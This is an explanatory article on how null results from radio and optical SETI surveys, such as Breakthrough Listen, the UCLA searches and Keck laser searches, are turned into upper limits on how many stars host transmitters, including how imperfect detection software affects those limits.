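# Upper limits on how many stars host extraterrestrial radio or laser transmitters

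## How a search that finds nothing sets an upper limit

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the branch of astronomy that looks for signs of technology beyond Earth. Radio searches began around 1960. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) reports that a key motive was the realisation that new radio telescopes could in principle exchange signals with one another over about ten light years. No search has found a confirmed signal.

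Astronomers turn these empty results into upper limits. An upper limit is the largest fraction of stars that could have transmitters, at a stated level of confidence, given that the search detected none. For example, astronomers might conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of these stars have a transmitter above 2 trillion watts. The limit means little unless they also state the frequency, the type of signal and the share of time the transmitter is on. To calculate the limit, they convert the telescope's noise into the power of the weakest transmitter it could have detected, and the number of stars into a fraction.

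### The signal and the interference

Most radio searches look for a narrowband signal, a tone only a few hertz wide. Margot (2026) explains in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that no astrophysical setting produces a signal narrower than about a millionth of its frequency. Many searches observe around 1.4 gigahertz (GHz), where a millionth of the frequency is more than a kilohertz, so a tone 3 hertz wide would point to technology. A transmitter also needs less power to be detected if it sends such a tone, because all of the power falls into one narrow channel of the receiver and competes only with the noise in that channel. The tone carries hardly any information but would suit a beacon, and Margot thinks nobody can assume such beacons exist or rule them out.

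A tone from another planet would not stay at one frequency. Transmitter and receiver both ride on rotating, orbiting bodies, and the Doppler effect turns their relative acceleration into a slow slide in frequency, the drift rate. For a transmitter on the equator of a planet of radius R that turns once in a period P, the largest drift rate is

drift rate = (4π²R / P²) × (ν / c),

where ν is the frequency and c the speed of light. Earth's own rotation contributes up to 0.16 hertz per second at 1.4 GHz. Over five minutes the tone slides by 48 hertz and crosses about 17 channels of 2.8 hertz each. Software that simply added up the five minutes would smear the signal over all of them and might lose it. The usual remedy is to try many drift rates in turn, shifting successive spectra against one another before adding them. Price, Enriquez and colleagues (2019), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search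 for Intelligent Life*, tried about 800 rates between −4 and +4 hertz per second. Their data came from Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year programme that began observing in 2016 and relies heavily on the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia.

Human transmitters also produce drifting narrow tones. Interference remains the main challenge at Green Bank, according to *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive* (2024), even though the telescope is in a federally protected radio-quiet zone. Navigation and communication satellites pass overhead all day. Interference from transmitters fixed to the ground is easy to remove. These transmitters do not accelerate relative to the telescope, so their tones usually have no drift, and many searches discard every signal with a drift rate of zero.

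For the rest, astronomers use on-off observing. The telescope points at the star for five minutes, then at a position several beamwidths away for five minutes, and completes this cycle three times in half an hour. A transmitter near the star should appear in every "on" pointing and in no "off" pointing. Local interference leaks into the receiver from the side almost wherever the dish points, so it tends to appear in both. In the 1.1–1.9 GHz band alone, Price and colleagues recorded 37 million detections, of which just under 16,000 appeared only in the "on" pointings. They inspected these by eye and attributed them all to interference.

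These filters can also remove a real signal. A transmitter that switched off before the third "on" pointing would fail the test, and a tone in the satellite bands might too. *A Search for Technosignatures Around 31 Sun-like Stars* (Margot, Pinchuk and colleagues, 2020) objected to the practice, common to several searches, of discarding all other detections within about a kilohertz of each strong one. This leaves large parts of the spectrum unexamined, and an upper limit that counts those parts as searched is too low.

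### From noise to a power threshold

Every receiver adds noise of its own to whatever comes from the sky. Radio astronomers express the total as the brightness of an imaginary source that would deliver the same amount, the system equivalent flux density (SEFD). It equals 2kT/A, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the noise temperature of the system and A the effective collecting area of the dish. At Green Bank T is about 20 kelvin and the dish has an efficiency of 72%, which works out at about 10 janskys. (A jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz.)

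A steady background of noise would do no harm, since one could subtract it. The difficulty lies in its fluctuations. In a channel of width Δν the noise amounts to SEFD × Δν. An observation of length τ contains about Δν × τ independent measurements of that noise, or twice as many if the receiver records both polarisations of the radio wave, and the average of N measurements fluctuates less than a single one by a factor of √N. Dividing the noise by that root, and multiplying by the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) that the search demands, gives the radiometer equation for a narrowband signal:

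F_min = S/N × SEFD × √(Δν / (n_pol × τ)).

F_min is the faintest detectable flux and n_pol is the number of polarisations. Breakthrough Listen's observations at Green Bank have 2.8-hertz channels, two polarisations and 300 seconds per pointing. The noise in one channel is 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre. Each pointing gives 2 × 2.8 × 300 = 1,680 independent measurements per channel, so the fluctuation is the noise divided by the square root of 1,680, about 41, which gives 6.8 × 10⁻²⁷ watts per square metre. The analysis by Price and colleagues required a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, so F_min is about 7 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre. Halving this threshold requires observing for four times as long.

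The next step is to find out how powerful a transmitter must be to deliver that flux. If it radiates evenly in all directions, then at a distance d its power has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the threshold is

EIRP_min = 4πd² × F_min.

Equivalent isotropic radiated power (EIRP) is the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright from Earth if it radiated evenly in all directions. At 50 parsecs, or 163 light years, a sphere of that radius has an area of 3 × 10³⁷ square metres and the threshold is 2 × 10¹² watts. At 500 parsecs the threshold is 100 times higher, 2 × 10¹⁴ watts. Any limit on EIRP therefore depends on distance. Surveys usually quote the threshold for their farthest star so that it holds for the whole sample, though they could have detected weaker transmitters around the nearer stars.

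The threshold is less sharp in practice than in the formula. Over long paths through the Galaxy, thin interstellar gas makes radio sources twinkle, much as air makes stars twinkle. For distant transmitters well away from the plane of the Galaxy, Margot estimates that a signal exactly at the threshold has only about a 30% chance of being detected, and that it must be about ten times stronger to have a 90% chance. The effect is negligible for stars within 50 parsecs.

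A transmitter can reach an EIRP of 2 trillion watts with far less power than that, because a dish concentrates its power into a beam. The EIRP is the transmitter's power times the antenna's gain, which is how many times brighter the beam is than if the same power were radiated equally in all directions. The standard comparison is the planetary radar of the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which astronomers used to bounce signals off planets and asteroids. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) gives it a power of about 1 megawatt and a gain of about 2 × 10⁷, for an EIRP of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. In a five-minute pointing, Green Bank could detect such a radar out to roughly 160 parsecs. At 50 parsecs, the signal would be ten times as strong as the weakest it could detect.

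With the same gain, a transmitter at 50 parsecs needs only 100 kilowatts to reach the threshold. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (Enriquez, Siemion and colleagues, 2017) does a similar calculation with a higher gain and a stricter S/N of 25, and gets 650 watts for a star 10 light years away, 65 kilowatts at 100 light years and 6.5 megawatts at 1,000. A beam with a gain of 2 × 10⁷ covers only about one twenty-millionth of the sky, and there is almost nothing to detect outside it, so in practice a limit on Arecibo-class transmitters applies only to those pointed at Earth. A transmitter that radiates evenly in all directions would need the full 2 × 10¹² watts, about a fifth of the paper's figure for humanity's total power use.

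Earth's ordinary emissions fall far below this threshold. Sheikh and colleagues use about 4 gigawatts for the peak emission of the world's LTE mobile networks and 1.32 megawatts for the EIRP of the Voyager spacecraft. Even if all 4 gigawatts fell into a single channel, the signal would be 500 times too weak for Green Bank to detect at 50 parsecs, and it actually spreads over bands up to 20 megahertz wide. Voyager's signal would drop below the threshold at about 0.13 light years, a small fraction of the distance to the nearest star. So a copy of present-day Earth could orbit every star in the sample and the search would still find nothing, unless one of their planetary radars happened to be pointing toward us during the observation and transmitting in the band being searched.

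### From an empty result to a fraction of stars

Suppose a fraction f of stars has a transmitter above the threshold, in the band the search covers. To detect one, the search must observe the star while the transmitter is on and pointed at Earth, which is the case for a fraction D of the time (the duty cycle). The software must also report the signal, which it does with probability η (the pipeline efficiency). The chance that a given observation ends in a detection is therefore p = f × η × D.

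The chance that n stars in a row yield nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger f is, the less likely an empty result becomes. The upper limit is the value of f at which that chance has fallen to 1 − CL, where CL is the confidence level: 5% for a confidence of 95%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − CL and solving for f gives the formula that Margot uses:

f = [1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)] / (η × D).

At 95% confidence, the numerator is very nearly 3/n once n exceeds about 20, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the software is perfect and the transmitter never switches off, the limit is then 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

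A search of 1,000 stars that finds no transmitters sets a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the fraction of stars that have them. If 0.3% of stars had transmitters, a sample of 1,000 would contain three on average, and about one sample in twenty would contain none by chance. The 95% refers only to how often such a sample would contain at least one. It is not the probability that the true fraction is below 0.3%, which would also depend on how plausible transmitters seemed before the search.

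If the transmitters point at Earth only 1% of the time (a duty cycle of 1%), the same 1,000 empty observations give a limit of 30%. At a duty cycle of 0.1% the formula gives 300%, so the search sets no limit. Even if every star in the sample had such a transmitter, the search would still come up empty more than a third of the time. Duty cycles this low are plausible. One antenna that served 1,000 stars in turn would spend 0.1% of its time on each. Margot, who also does radar astronomy, reports transmitting with a 70-metre antenna for more than 85 hours over some 20 years, about 0.05% of the time, and those transmissions were aimed at targets in the solar system. Published limits nearly always assume a duty cycle of 100%, and it is easy to overlook how much they depend on that assumption.

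The formula also assumes that a transmitter is either on or off for the whole observation, which does not hold for brief signals. In on-off observing, a beam that swept across Earth for one minute could be bright enough to detect and still be rejected, because it would be missing from two of the three "on" pointings. Repeat visits give more chances to catch a transmitter that stays on for hours and then turns off for weeks, but they add little for one that is always on. The limit strictly applies only to the stars observed. Extending it to all stars within 50 parsecs requires the sample to be representative of them.

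A limit of 30% is weak, but Wright and colleagues defend weak limits as the start of a series of stronger ones. They recall a referee who complained about an early experiment on solar neutrinos, comparing it to someone who stands on a mountain, reaches for the moon and concludes that the moon is more than eight feet away.

### Scoring how much a search has covered

Limits from different surveys are hard to compare, because each has its own threshold, band and sample. Astronomers have therefore devised single scores for the amount of searching done. The best known is the Drake figure of merit, after Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search:

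DFM = Δν_tot × Ω / F_min^(3/2).

Here Δν_tot is the total bandwidth, Ω is the fraction of the sky covered, and F_min is the faintest detectable flux. The exponent 3/2 follows from how flux and volume change with distance. Flux falls with the square of distance, so the maximum distance at which a search can detect a given transmitter is proportional to 1/√F_min. The volume within that distance is proportional to the cube of the distance, and therefore to 1/F_min^(3/2).

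A search that covers 0.309 GHz of bandwidth and 11 millionths of the sky (roughly thirty Green Bank pointings), with a sensitivity limit F_min of 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre, has a Drake figure of 0.309 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻²⁵)^(3/2), or about 1.1 × 10³² GHz m³ W^(−3/2). Halving F_min would multiply this figure by 2.8 but take four times as long per pointing. In the same time, the telescope could cover four times as much sky at the original sensitivity, which would quadruple the figure. For a given observing time, wide searches therefore get a higher Drake figure than deep ones.

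It leaves out the drift rates that the software searched and how efficiently the software finds signals. It also leaves out where the stars are, so a patch of apparently blank sky counts as much as a patch with a nearby star.

In 2023, Margot's group modified the Drake figure to account for drift rates and efficiency, multiplying the original by the pipeline efficiency and by the largest drift rate searched, expressed as a fraction of the observing frequency. A search out to 8.88 hertz per second at 1.42 GHz has a fractional drift of 6.24 nanohertz. If the search in the example recovered 90% of signals over that range, its modified score would be about 6 × 10³². With software that recovered 10% of signals over a third of the range, the same observations would score 27 times lower. Whether drift range should affect the score this much is debatable, because the score gives every drift rate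 equal weight, yet Price and colleagues cite simulations of planet formation in which the rotation of most planets below ten Earth masses produces fractional drifts of less than 0.65 nanohertz.

Enriquez and colleagues took up the question of where the stars are. Their transmitter-rate figure of merit counts stars instead of volume:

CWTFM = ζ × EIRP_min / (N_stars × ν_rel).

N_stars is the number of stars, ν_rel is the bandwidth divided by the central frequency, and ζ is a constant chosen so that a survey of 1,000 stars with a threshold of 10¹³ watts and a ν_rel of one half scores 1. A lower score is better. Enriquez and colleagues' own survey had 692 stars, a threshold of 5.2 × 10¹² watts and 0.66 GHz of usable bandwidth around 1.5 GHz, which gives 0.85. The score still omits efficiency and drift range, and they acknowledged that many researchers had never reported the drift rates their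 searches covered.

Wright and colleagues asked a different question: what share of all the searching that one could do has anyone done? They pictured the possibilities as a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions. Three are the position of the transmitter in space. The others are the sensitivity of the search, the central frequency, the width of the signal, how often it repeats and its polarisation. The haystack fraction is the volume searched divided by the total volume. The total is finite only because someone has drawn boundaries, and Wright and colleagues drew theirs at:

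- an EIRP of at least 10¹³ watts
- a distance of up to 10,000 parsecs, over the whole sky
- central frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 GHz
- signals up to 20 megahertz wide
- repetition at least once a year, with any polarisation

By this measure, the survey of 692 stars covered 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the haystack, and a set of major radio searches up to 2018 together covered 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸. Wright and colleagues compare the larger fraction to about 8,000 litres of water out of all Earth's oceans, a volume between that of a large hot tub and a small swimming pool.

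The smaller number is the product of four factors. Five minutes out of a year is one part in 100,000. The survey covered one part in 4,000 of the sky and one part in 140 of the frequency range. The remaining factor, about one in 45 million, arises because a transmitter of 10¹³ watts is far too faint for Green Bank to detect across most of the Galaxy, and fainter still in each channel if it spreads its power over megahertz. Much of the reason the number is so small is therefore where the haystack's boundaries were set. The haystack's volume grows as the fifth power of its outer distance, with three powers from the volume of space and two from the extra sensitivity needed to detect a more distant transmitter. Moving that boundary in from 10,000 to 1,000 parsecs shrinks the haystack 100,000-fold and the searched part about 1,000-fold, so the fraction searched rises a hundredfold with no new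 observations.

Other boundaries give very different answers. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), Jill Tarter and colleagues estimated in 2010 that searches had covered between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of a nine-dimensional haystack. That range spans a factor of 30 million entirely because the assumed lifetime of a transmitter varies from 100 years to 3 billion. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) notes that the haystack of Wright and colleagues is heavily biased towards high frequencies and gives every part of the volume the same weight, however unlikely it is to contain a transmitter.

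Wright and colleagues gave much the same warning. They noted that 100% of one small haystack had already been searched: continuous narrowband transmitters near the 692 stars, operating between 1.1 and 1.9 GHz and above 5.2 × 10¹² watts, whose signals arrived during the observations. This assumes that the software would have detected every such transmitter.

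## Narrowband radio surveys and the tests of their software

### The Breakthrough Listen surveys

Most published limits on transmitters around nearby stars come from Breakthrough Listen, whose original ten-year term ends in 2026. It aimed to survey a million stars. The largest of the three searches below covered 2,623, about 0.26% of that goal.

Enriquez and colleagues published the first results, for 692 stars within 50 parsecs. They observed at Green Bank from 1.1 to 1.9 GHz, except where a filter blocks a nearby radar. Their software, turboSETI, searched drift rates up to 2 hertz per second in either direction and produced 29 million detections. To count as a candidate, a drifting signal had to exceed a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 in every "on" pointing and stay below 20 in the "off" pointings. The gap between the two thresholds removes interference that fades only a little when the telescope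 turns away.

Eleven signals passed. Eight were near 1,380 megahertz, where air traffic radar and GPS operate, and showed a wide range of drift rates at once. Two others, between 1,520 and 1,530 megahertz, were faintly visible in the "off" pointings, just under the threshold. The last had a complicated structure that also appeared in every "off" pointing. Enriquez and colleagues attributed all eleven to human transmitters and concluded that fewer than about 0.1% of stellar systems within 50 parsecs have a transmitter of the kind they looked for. They give the transmitter's power as about 10¹³ watts in the summary and 5.2 × 10¹² watts in their table.

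Price and colleagues reanalysed these observations and added new ones, for a total of 1,327 stars. They lowered the signal-to-noise threshold to 10, doubled the range of drift rates and brought in a second receiver at Green Bank and the 64-metre Parkes telescope in Australia. Of 51.7 million detections, about 21,000 appeared only in the "on" pointings, and none survived inspection. Parkes contributed just 77 of those 21,000, because few satellites transmit in the band it covered. With a stated confidence of 95%, the limits were:

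- 0.45% of stars at 1.1–1.9 GHz, from 882 stars, above 2.1 × 10¹² watts
- 0.37% at 1.8–2.8 GHz, from 1,005 stars, above 2.1 × 10¹² watts
- 2.0% at 2.6–3.45 GHz, from 189 stars, above 9.1 × 10¹² watts

In *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*, Painter, Croft and colleagues then searched most of the programme's Green Bank archive, which held 3,165 hours of observations in four bands between 1.1 and 11.2 GHz. Instead of turboSETI, they used a statistical test based on kurtosis, a measure of how far extreme values stand out. They divided each band into blocks 2.86 kilohertz wide and calculated the kurtosis of each. Pure noise has a kurtosis near zero, and a strong tone raises it. They kept blocks with a high kurtosis in most "on" pointings and a low one in every "off" pointing. This reduced 24 million blocks to 175,000, and further filters left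 14,168 to inspect by eye.

Painter and colleagues found no clear trace in the "off" pointings for 75 of the narrowband signals they inspected. They attributed these to interference too, often because a signal with the same drift rate appeared at nearly the same frequency in observations of another star, in one case a month earlier. They concluded that less than 1% of stars have a transmitter with more than about 0.3 times the power of the Arecibo radar. For stars within 50 parsecs, the limits range from 0.38% to 0.91% depending on the band, at powers of 2 to 3 × 10¹² watts. These limits apply only to the frequencies they analysed, which made up 57% of the 1.1–1.9 GHz band because the rest had too much interference.

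### Checking the percentages

These three sets of limits were calculated in different ways. The 0.1% limit from Enriquez and colleagues is close to one star in 692, or 0.14%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43% at 95% confidence. If exactly 0.1% of stars had transmitters, a sample of 692 would include no stars with transmitters about half the time (0.999 to the power 692 is 0.50), so the published limit has a confidence of about 50%.

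Price and colleagues assumed that each observation had only a 50% chance of detecting a signal, because interference might hide it. With that assumption, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.68% for 882 stars at 95% confidence, but they published 0.45%. For the other two receivers, it gives 0.60% and 3.1%, but they published 0.37% and 2.0%. Their published limits correspond to a confidence of about 85%.

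The limits from the archive search are 3/n, where n is the number of stars, which gives 0.38% for 798 stars and 0.91% for 328. This calculation is right for a search that never misses a signal. How close these searches come to that affects the limits more than the choice of formula does.

### What the software misses

Enriquez and colleagues tested their software on the signal from the Voyager 1 spacecraft. The test showed that the software can find a narrow drifting tone, but did not measure how often the software misses one. Price and colleagues called their own limits coarse and suggested adding artificial signals to real data to see how many the software recovered. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which also searches with the Green Bank Telescope, carried out such injection tests.

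Margot and colleagues traced the main weakness to the way Breakthrough Listen stores its data. A spectrum with channels 2.79 hertz wide takes about 0.36 seconds to record. To save space, the programme averages 51 successive spectra and stores only the average, which covers 18 seconds. A tone that drifts at 4 hertz per second moves 73 hertz in that time and crosses 26 channels, leaving only about 4% of its power in any one channel. The software can follow the tone by shifting one average against the next, but it cannot undo the smearing within each average. Smearing begins at a drift rate of 0.15 hertz per second, slightly less than Earth's rotation alone can cause at 1.4 GHz.

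Enriquez and colleagues knew of this limit and wrote that turboSETI overcame it by shifting the data before adding them up. Margot and colleagues ran turboSETI on artificial tones without noise and found that it did not overcome the limit. At drift rates above 0.15 hertz per second, the share of a tone's power that turboSETI recovered fell in inverse proportion to the drift rate. Margot and colleagues estimate that it recovers an average of 16.5% of the power over the range of drift rates that Price and colleagues searched.

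The UCLA software keeps every spectrum, and a tone can drift at up to 8.88 hertz per second before it smears. But the software recovers only 72% of the power on average, because its fast summing method follows each drift path approximately. To keep the raw data, the group rounds it to 2 bits per sample, whereas Breakthrough Listen records 8. Price and colleagues point out that this rounding lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 12% and distorts strong signals, which can produce spurious detections.

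In a preliminary injection test, Margot and colleagues added 10,000 artificial signals to their spectra, each in two scans of the same star. The software found 93% of them. Most of the signals it missed were in crowded bands, where they often crossed a stronger tone. The test skipped the early stages of processing, so the group later repeated it by adding 10,000 signals to the raw data, at about twice the detection threshold and with drift rates spread evenly over the full range. They report that the software recovered 94%, or 98.7% outside the most crowded bands.

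The group then imitated the Breakthrough Listen process on the same data by averaging 51 spectra and running turboSETI. This process recovered 5.7% of the signals. Nearly all of the recovered signals drifted at less than 1 hertz per second. Within the ranges of drift rates that the published surveys covered, the process recovered 12.7% of signals drifting at up to 4 hertz per second and 25.3% of those drifting at up to 2 hertz per second.

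Breakthrough Listen's own researchers also found that turboSETI was less sensitive than its nominal threshold implied. In *Technosignature Search of 97 Nearby Galaxies* (2024), Choza, Bautista and colleagues ran the software with a nominal signal-to-noise threshold of 10, but after testing it with injected signals they used a threshold of 33 to calculate their sensitivity. Painter and colleagues apply the same correction to earlier surveys when comparing them with their own. It raises the transmitter power needed for detection by a factor of 3.3, so Price and colleagues' figure of 2.1 × 10¹² watts becomes about 7 × 10¹² watts. It is unclear how far this correction overlaps with the UCLA efficiencies, and applying both could count some of the same losses twice.

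### How much the limits change

With an efficiency of 25.3%, the limit from 692 stars rises from 0.43% with perfect software to 1.7%, which is seventeen times the published figure. For the 882 stars of Price and colleagues, an efficiency of 12.7% gives a limit of 2.7%, six times what they published. A search of 28 stars would set a limit of 10% with perfect software and 80% with the same 12.7% efficiency, at which a search of 20 stars would set no limit.

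These corrections assume that every drift rate in the range is equally likely. But Choza and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2023), who expect most planets to produce slow drifts, which the software handles better. Li and colleagues modelled the drift rates of known exoplanets and of a simulated population. The simulation matters because the planets that are easiest to discover orbit close to their stars, where accelerations are large, so a catalogue of known planets exaggerates the typical drift.

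In the injection test, about 1,130 of the 10,000 signals drifted by less than 1 hertz per second, and the imitation of Breakthrough Listen's process recovered half of them. If all transmitters' signals drifted that slowly, the limit from 692 stars would be about 0.9%, which is half the corrected figure and nine times the published one.

The efficiencies also depend on how strong the artificial signals were. Smearing dilutes a signal, but a strong enough one would still cross the threshold. At the fastest drift that Enriquez and colleagues searched, the tone crosses 13 channels per average, so a transmitter 13 times as powerful would make up for the loss. Leaving interference aside, their survey therefore supports an upper limit of 1.7% of stars for transmitters somewhat above the nominal threshold, and 0.43% for those above roughly 7 × 10¹³ watts, about three times the EIRP of the Arecibo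 radar. It does not support a limit of 0.1% at 5 × 10¹² watts.

turboSETI also missed real signals. In observations that Price and colleagues had already searched, Painter and colleagues found several dozen blocks with candidates at least as interesting as the ones turboSETI had picked out. All were interference, but a transmitter with a similar signal could have gone unnoticed.

The newer method also misses some signals. Price and colleagues had illustrated eight of their best candidates. Two were at frequencies that the archive search excluded, and it flagged three of the other six. It missed two because other interference shared their block and one because a filter misclassified it as a broadband burst. Six signals are too few to measure the method's efficiency, but if it did miss half of all real signals, its limits would double and exceed the headline 1% in two of the four bands.

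### Background stars

At 1.4 GHz the Green Bank beam is about 9 arcminutes wide, a little under a third of the full Moon's diameter, so each pointing also covers hundreds of stars behind or beside the target. Counting them enlarges the sample without new observations.

In 2020, Wlodarczyk-Sroka, Garrett and Siemion used distances from the Gaia space telescope to include other stars that lay in the beams of the survey by Price and colleagues, which raised the sample from 1,327 stars to 288,315. The UCLA group has pointed at 151 targets since 2016, but Margot counts 70,857 known stars in those beams. The group's searches produced 106 million detections, all of which it attributes to human transmitters. In 2025, Mason and colleagues used a model to estimate that their sample included 6.2 million stars, though their limit holds only for signals with almost no drift in frequency.

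The table gives the limits for transmitters that are always on and pointed at Earth. The UCLA limits are at 95% confidence and account for the measured efficiency of 94%. For the 2020 study, the powers are estimates based on Green Bank's sensitivity, and the figures after the arrows are the UCLA group's approximate corrections for missed signals.

| Search | Distance | Minimum EIRP (watts) | Upper limit | Signals covered |
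|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA group, fields of 2020–23 only | 100 parsecs | 1.35 × 10¹³ | 6.6% of stars | 1.15–1.73 GHz, drift up to 8.9 Hz/s |
| Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues | 100 parsecs | about 10¹³ | 0.061% → 0.6% of stars | 1.1–3.45 GHz, drift up to 4 Hz/s |
| Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues | 1,000 parsecs | about 10¹⁵ | 0.005% → 0.05% of main-sequence stars | as above |
| Margot | 1,000 parsecs | 1.35 × 10¹⁵ | 0.066% of stars | 1.15–1.73 GHz, drift up to 8.9 Hz/s |
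| Margot | 20,000 light years (6,100 parsecs) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0063% of stars | as above |
| Mason and colleagues | 2,500 parsecs | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.001% of stars | almost no drift |
| Choza and colleagues | up to 29 million parsecs | 2.3–3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.7% of galaxies | 1.1–11.2 GHz, drift up to 4 Hz/s |

The percentages fall because the searches reach more stars, which requires assuming more powerful transmitters. In Margot's results, extending the range from 1,000 parsecs to 20,000 light years lowers the limit tenfold and raises the transmitter power by a factor of 37, to 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. This is equivalent to about 2,300 Arecibo radars. An antenna with Arecibo's gain would need 2.5 gigawatts to reach it, the output of a couple of large power stations.

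The 0.0063% limit therefore barely constrains how many stars host transmitters like the ones humans have built. The UCLA searches can detect an Arecibo radar only out to 127 parsecs, so their result would be the same even if every star beyond that distance had one pointed at Earth. The limit also does not account for the twinkling of distant radio sources, which can raise the power needed for a reliable detection about tenfold.

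### Other galaxies

The same tradeoff is most extreme in searches of galaxies. Choza and colleagues observed the centres of 97 galaxies, each with up to billions of stars in the beam, and concluded that at most 3.7% of galaxies could have a detectable transmitter. (The rule of three gives 3.1%; their figure corresponds to a confidence of 97.5%.) Their paper's summary gives the power needed for detection as around 10²⁶ watts, but its table gives 2.3 to 3.5 × 10²⁴ watts, which agrees with Green Bank's sensitivity at the distance of the farthest galaxy. They note that a transmitter 10 million parsecs away could reduce the power it needs by a factor of 4 million by aiming only at the inner part of the Milky Way.

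The lowest upper limit on the fraction of individual stars with transmitters comes from a search of the Andromeda and Triangulum galaxies that Gray and Mooley published in 2017. Enriquez and colleagues list the search as covering about a trillion stars, with a detection threshold of 2 × 10²¹ watts and a band only 1 megahertz wide. By the rule of three, at most about three stars in a trillion could have a transmitter above that threshold in that band.

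To turn a limit at high power into one at low power, astronomers have to assume how much rarer powerful transmitters are than weak ones. Enriquez and colleagues, following earlier work, assume that the number of transmitters follows a decreasing power law in EIRP, and they cite an exponent of about 0.5 for Earth's strongest radars. If the number of transmitters above a given power fell as the inverse square root of that power everywhere in the Galaxy, Margot's limit of 0.0063% at 5 × 10¹⁶ watts would imply a limit of 0.4% at 1.35 × 10¹³ watts. A perfect search of 700 nearby stars would give about the same limit directly, whereas the extrapolated limit depends on alien transmitters having the same spread of powers as human radars.

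## Searches for lasers and for broadband radio signals

The limits described so far apply to transmitters that send narrow radio tones. The searches that set those limits could not detect a laser, and their software is not designed to find radio signals spread over megahertz or gigahertz. Astronomers have looked for both in other searches.

### How a laser can outshine a star

A laser or radio beam spreads at an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the diameter of the transmitting mirror or dish. For green light of 500 nanometres and a 10-metre mirror, the size of the largest telescopes on Earth, the angle is 5 × 10⁻⁸ radians, or 0.01 arcseconds. At 50 parsecs the beam is about half as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. It covers about one part in 5 × 10¹⁵ of the transmitter's sky, so laser searches can set limits only on lasers aimed at Earth. A laser aimed at the Sun could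 miss Earth, since Earth's orbit is about four times as wide as the beam. The operators would have to aim at the place where Earth will be when the light arrives 163 years later.

The narrow beam also allows a modest laser to compete with a star. Reines and Marcy (2002), in *Optical SETI*, give the power a laser needs as

P = L × (1/4π)(λ/a)² × (1/N) × n√2 / (S/N),

where L is the star's luminosity, λ the wavelength, a the diameter of the transmitting mirror, N the number of wavelength slots over which a spectrograph spreads the starlight, S/N the signal-to-noise ratio of each spectrum and n the number of times by which the laser must exceed the noise. A star like the Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, but only about 6 × 10¹⁰ watts of that goes into the cone that a 10-metre mirror would illuminate at 450 nanometres. Spreading this over 53,000 slots leaves 1.2 megawatts in the slot that contains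 the laser line. The laser only has to exceed the noise in that slot, which is 0.7% of the starlight when astronomers compare two spectra with a signal-to-noise ratio of 200. Requiring six times the noise gives a threshold of about 50 kilowatts.

The formula does not include distance, because the light from the star and the laser fades by the same factor as distance increases. Fainter stars need longer exposures, but the threshold stays the same, whereas the threshold for a radio transmitter rises with the square of its distance. The laser threshold depends strongly on the size of the mirror. A 1-metre mirror would spread the light over 100 times the area and raise the threshold to 5 megawatts.

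### Searches for narrow lines in starlight

Reines and Marcy examined 577 stars, most of them within 50 parsecs, using about 12,500 spectra from a planet search at the 10-metre Keck 1 telescope in Hawaii. They subtracted a reference spectrum of each star and looked for bright lines in what remained. A line narrower than the spectrograph's blurring could not have passed through the optics, so they rejected such lines as cosmic rays hitting the detector. About 13 candidates per star remained, most or all of them also cosmic rays. They then looked for clusters of candidates at one wavelength, which random hits would not produce, and found no laser. The search would have missed any laser that shone steadily at a fixed wavelength relative to its star, because the subtraction would have cancelled it.

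In *A Search for Laser Emission with Megawatt Thresholds from 5600 FGKM Stars*, Tellis and Marcy (2017) searched about 68,000 Keck spectra, covering almost all visible wavelengths, for laser lines that stood above the star's own spectrum. Their detection threshold was the brightness at which the software recovered 80% of the laser lines in an injection test. For a laser transmitted from a 10-metre mirror, the threshold ranges from a few kilowatts around the faintest red stars to 13 megawatts around stars somewhat hotter than the Sun.

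The software flagged 5,023 candidates, all of which were later ruled out. More than half came from defects in the spectrograph or the data processing, and 1,575 were tracks of cosmic rays and other particles. The rest were lines from the stars or from Earth's atmosphere. One spectrum contained five evenly spaced lines that were probably artificial, but their light filled the spectrograph's whole entrance slit, as light from a source near the telescope would, instead of appearing as a point, as a distant laser would.

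Tellis and Marcy estimate that the 5,600 stars have about 2,000 warm, Earth-size planets and conclude that at most 0.1% of such planets have lasers beamed at us. They give no confidence level, but their limit corresponds to about 86% confidence. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.15% of planets, or 0.054% of stars. Allowing for the 80% recovery rate raises the limit for stars to 0.067%. These calculations assume that every laser was on and aimed at Earth during an observation.

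Fields and Goodman (2025), in *A 2821 Star Optical SETI Survey using ESO HARPS archival data*, searched spectra from HARPS, a planet-hunting spectrograph on a 3.6-metre telescope in Chile. They analysed one spectrum of each star and found 285 candidate laser signals, half of which were cosmic rays. Eight candidates remained after further tests, and they found a ninth in 1,835 more spectra of the same stars. Their software did not detect any of the nine again at the same wavelength.

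The most promising candidate, from a star similar to the Sun, was a single narrow line that matched no known atmospheric glow, satellite laser or stellar emission. But the same line appeared in the spectra of six other stars observed within two hours that night, at exactly the same position on the detector. Light from seven stars would have had seven different Doppler shifts, so the source had to be on or near Earth. The same check eliminated three other candidates.

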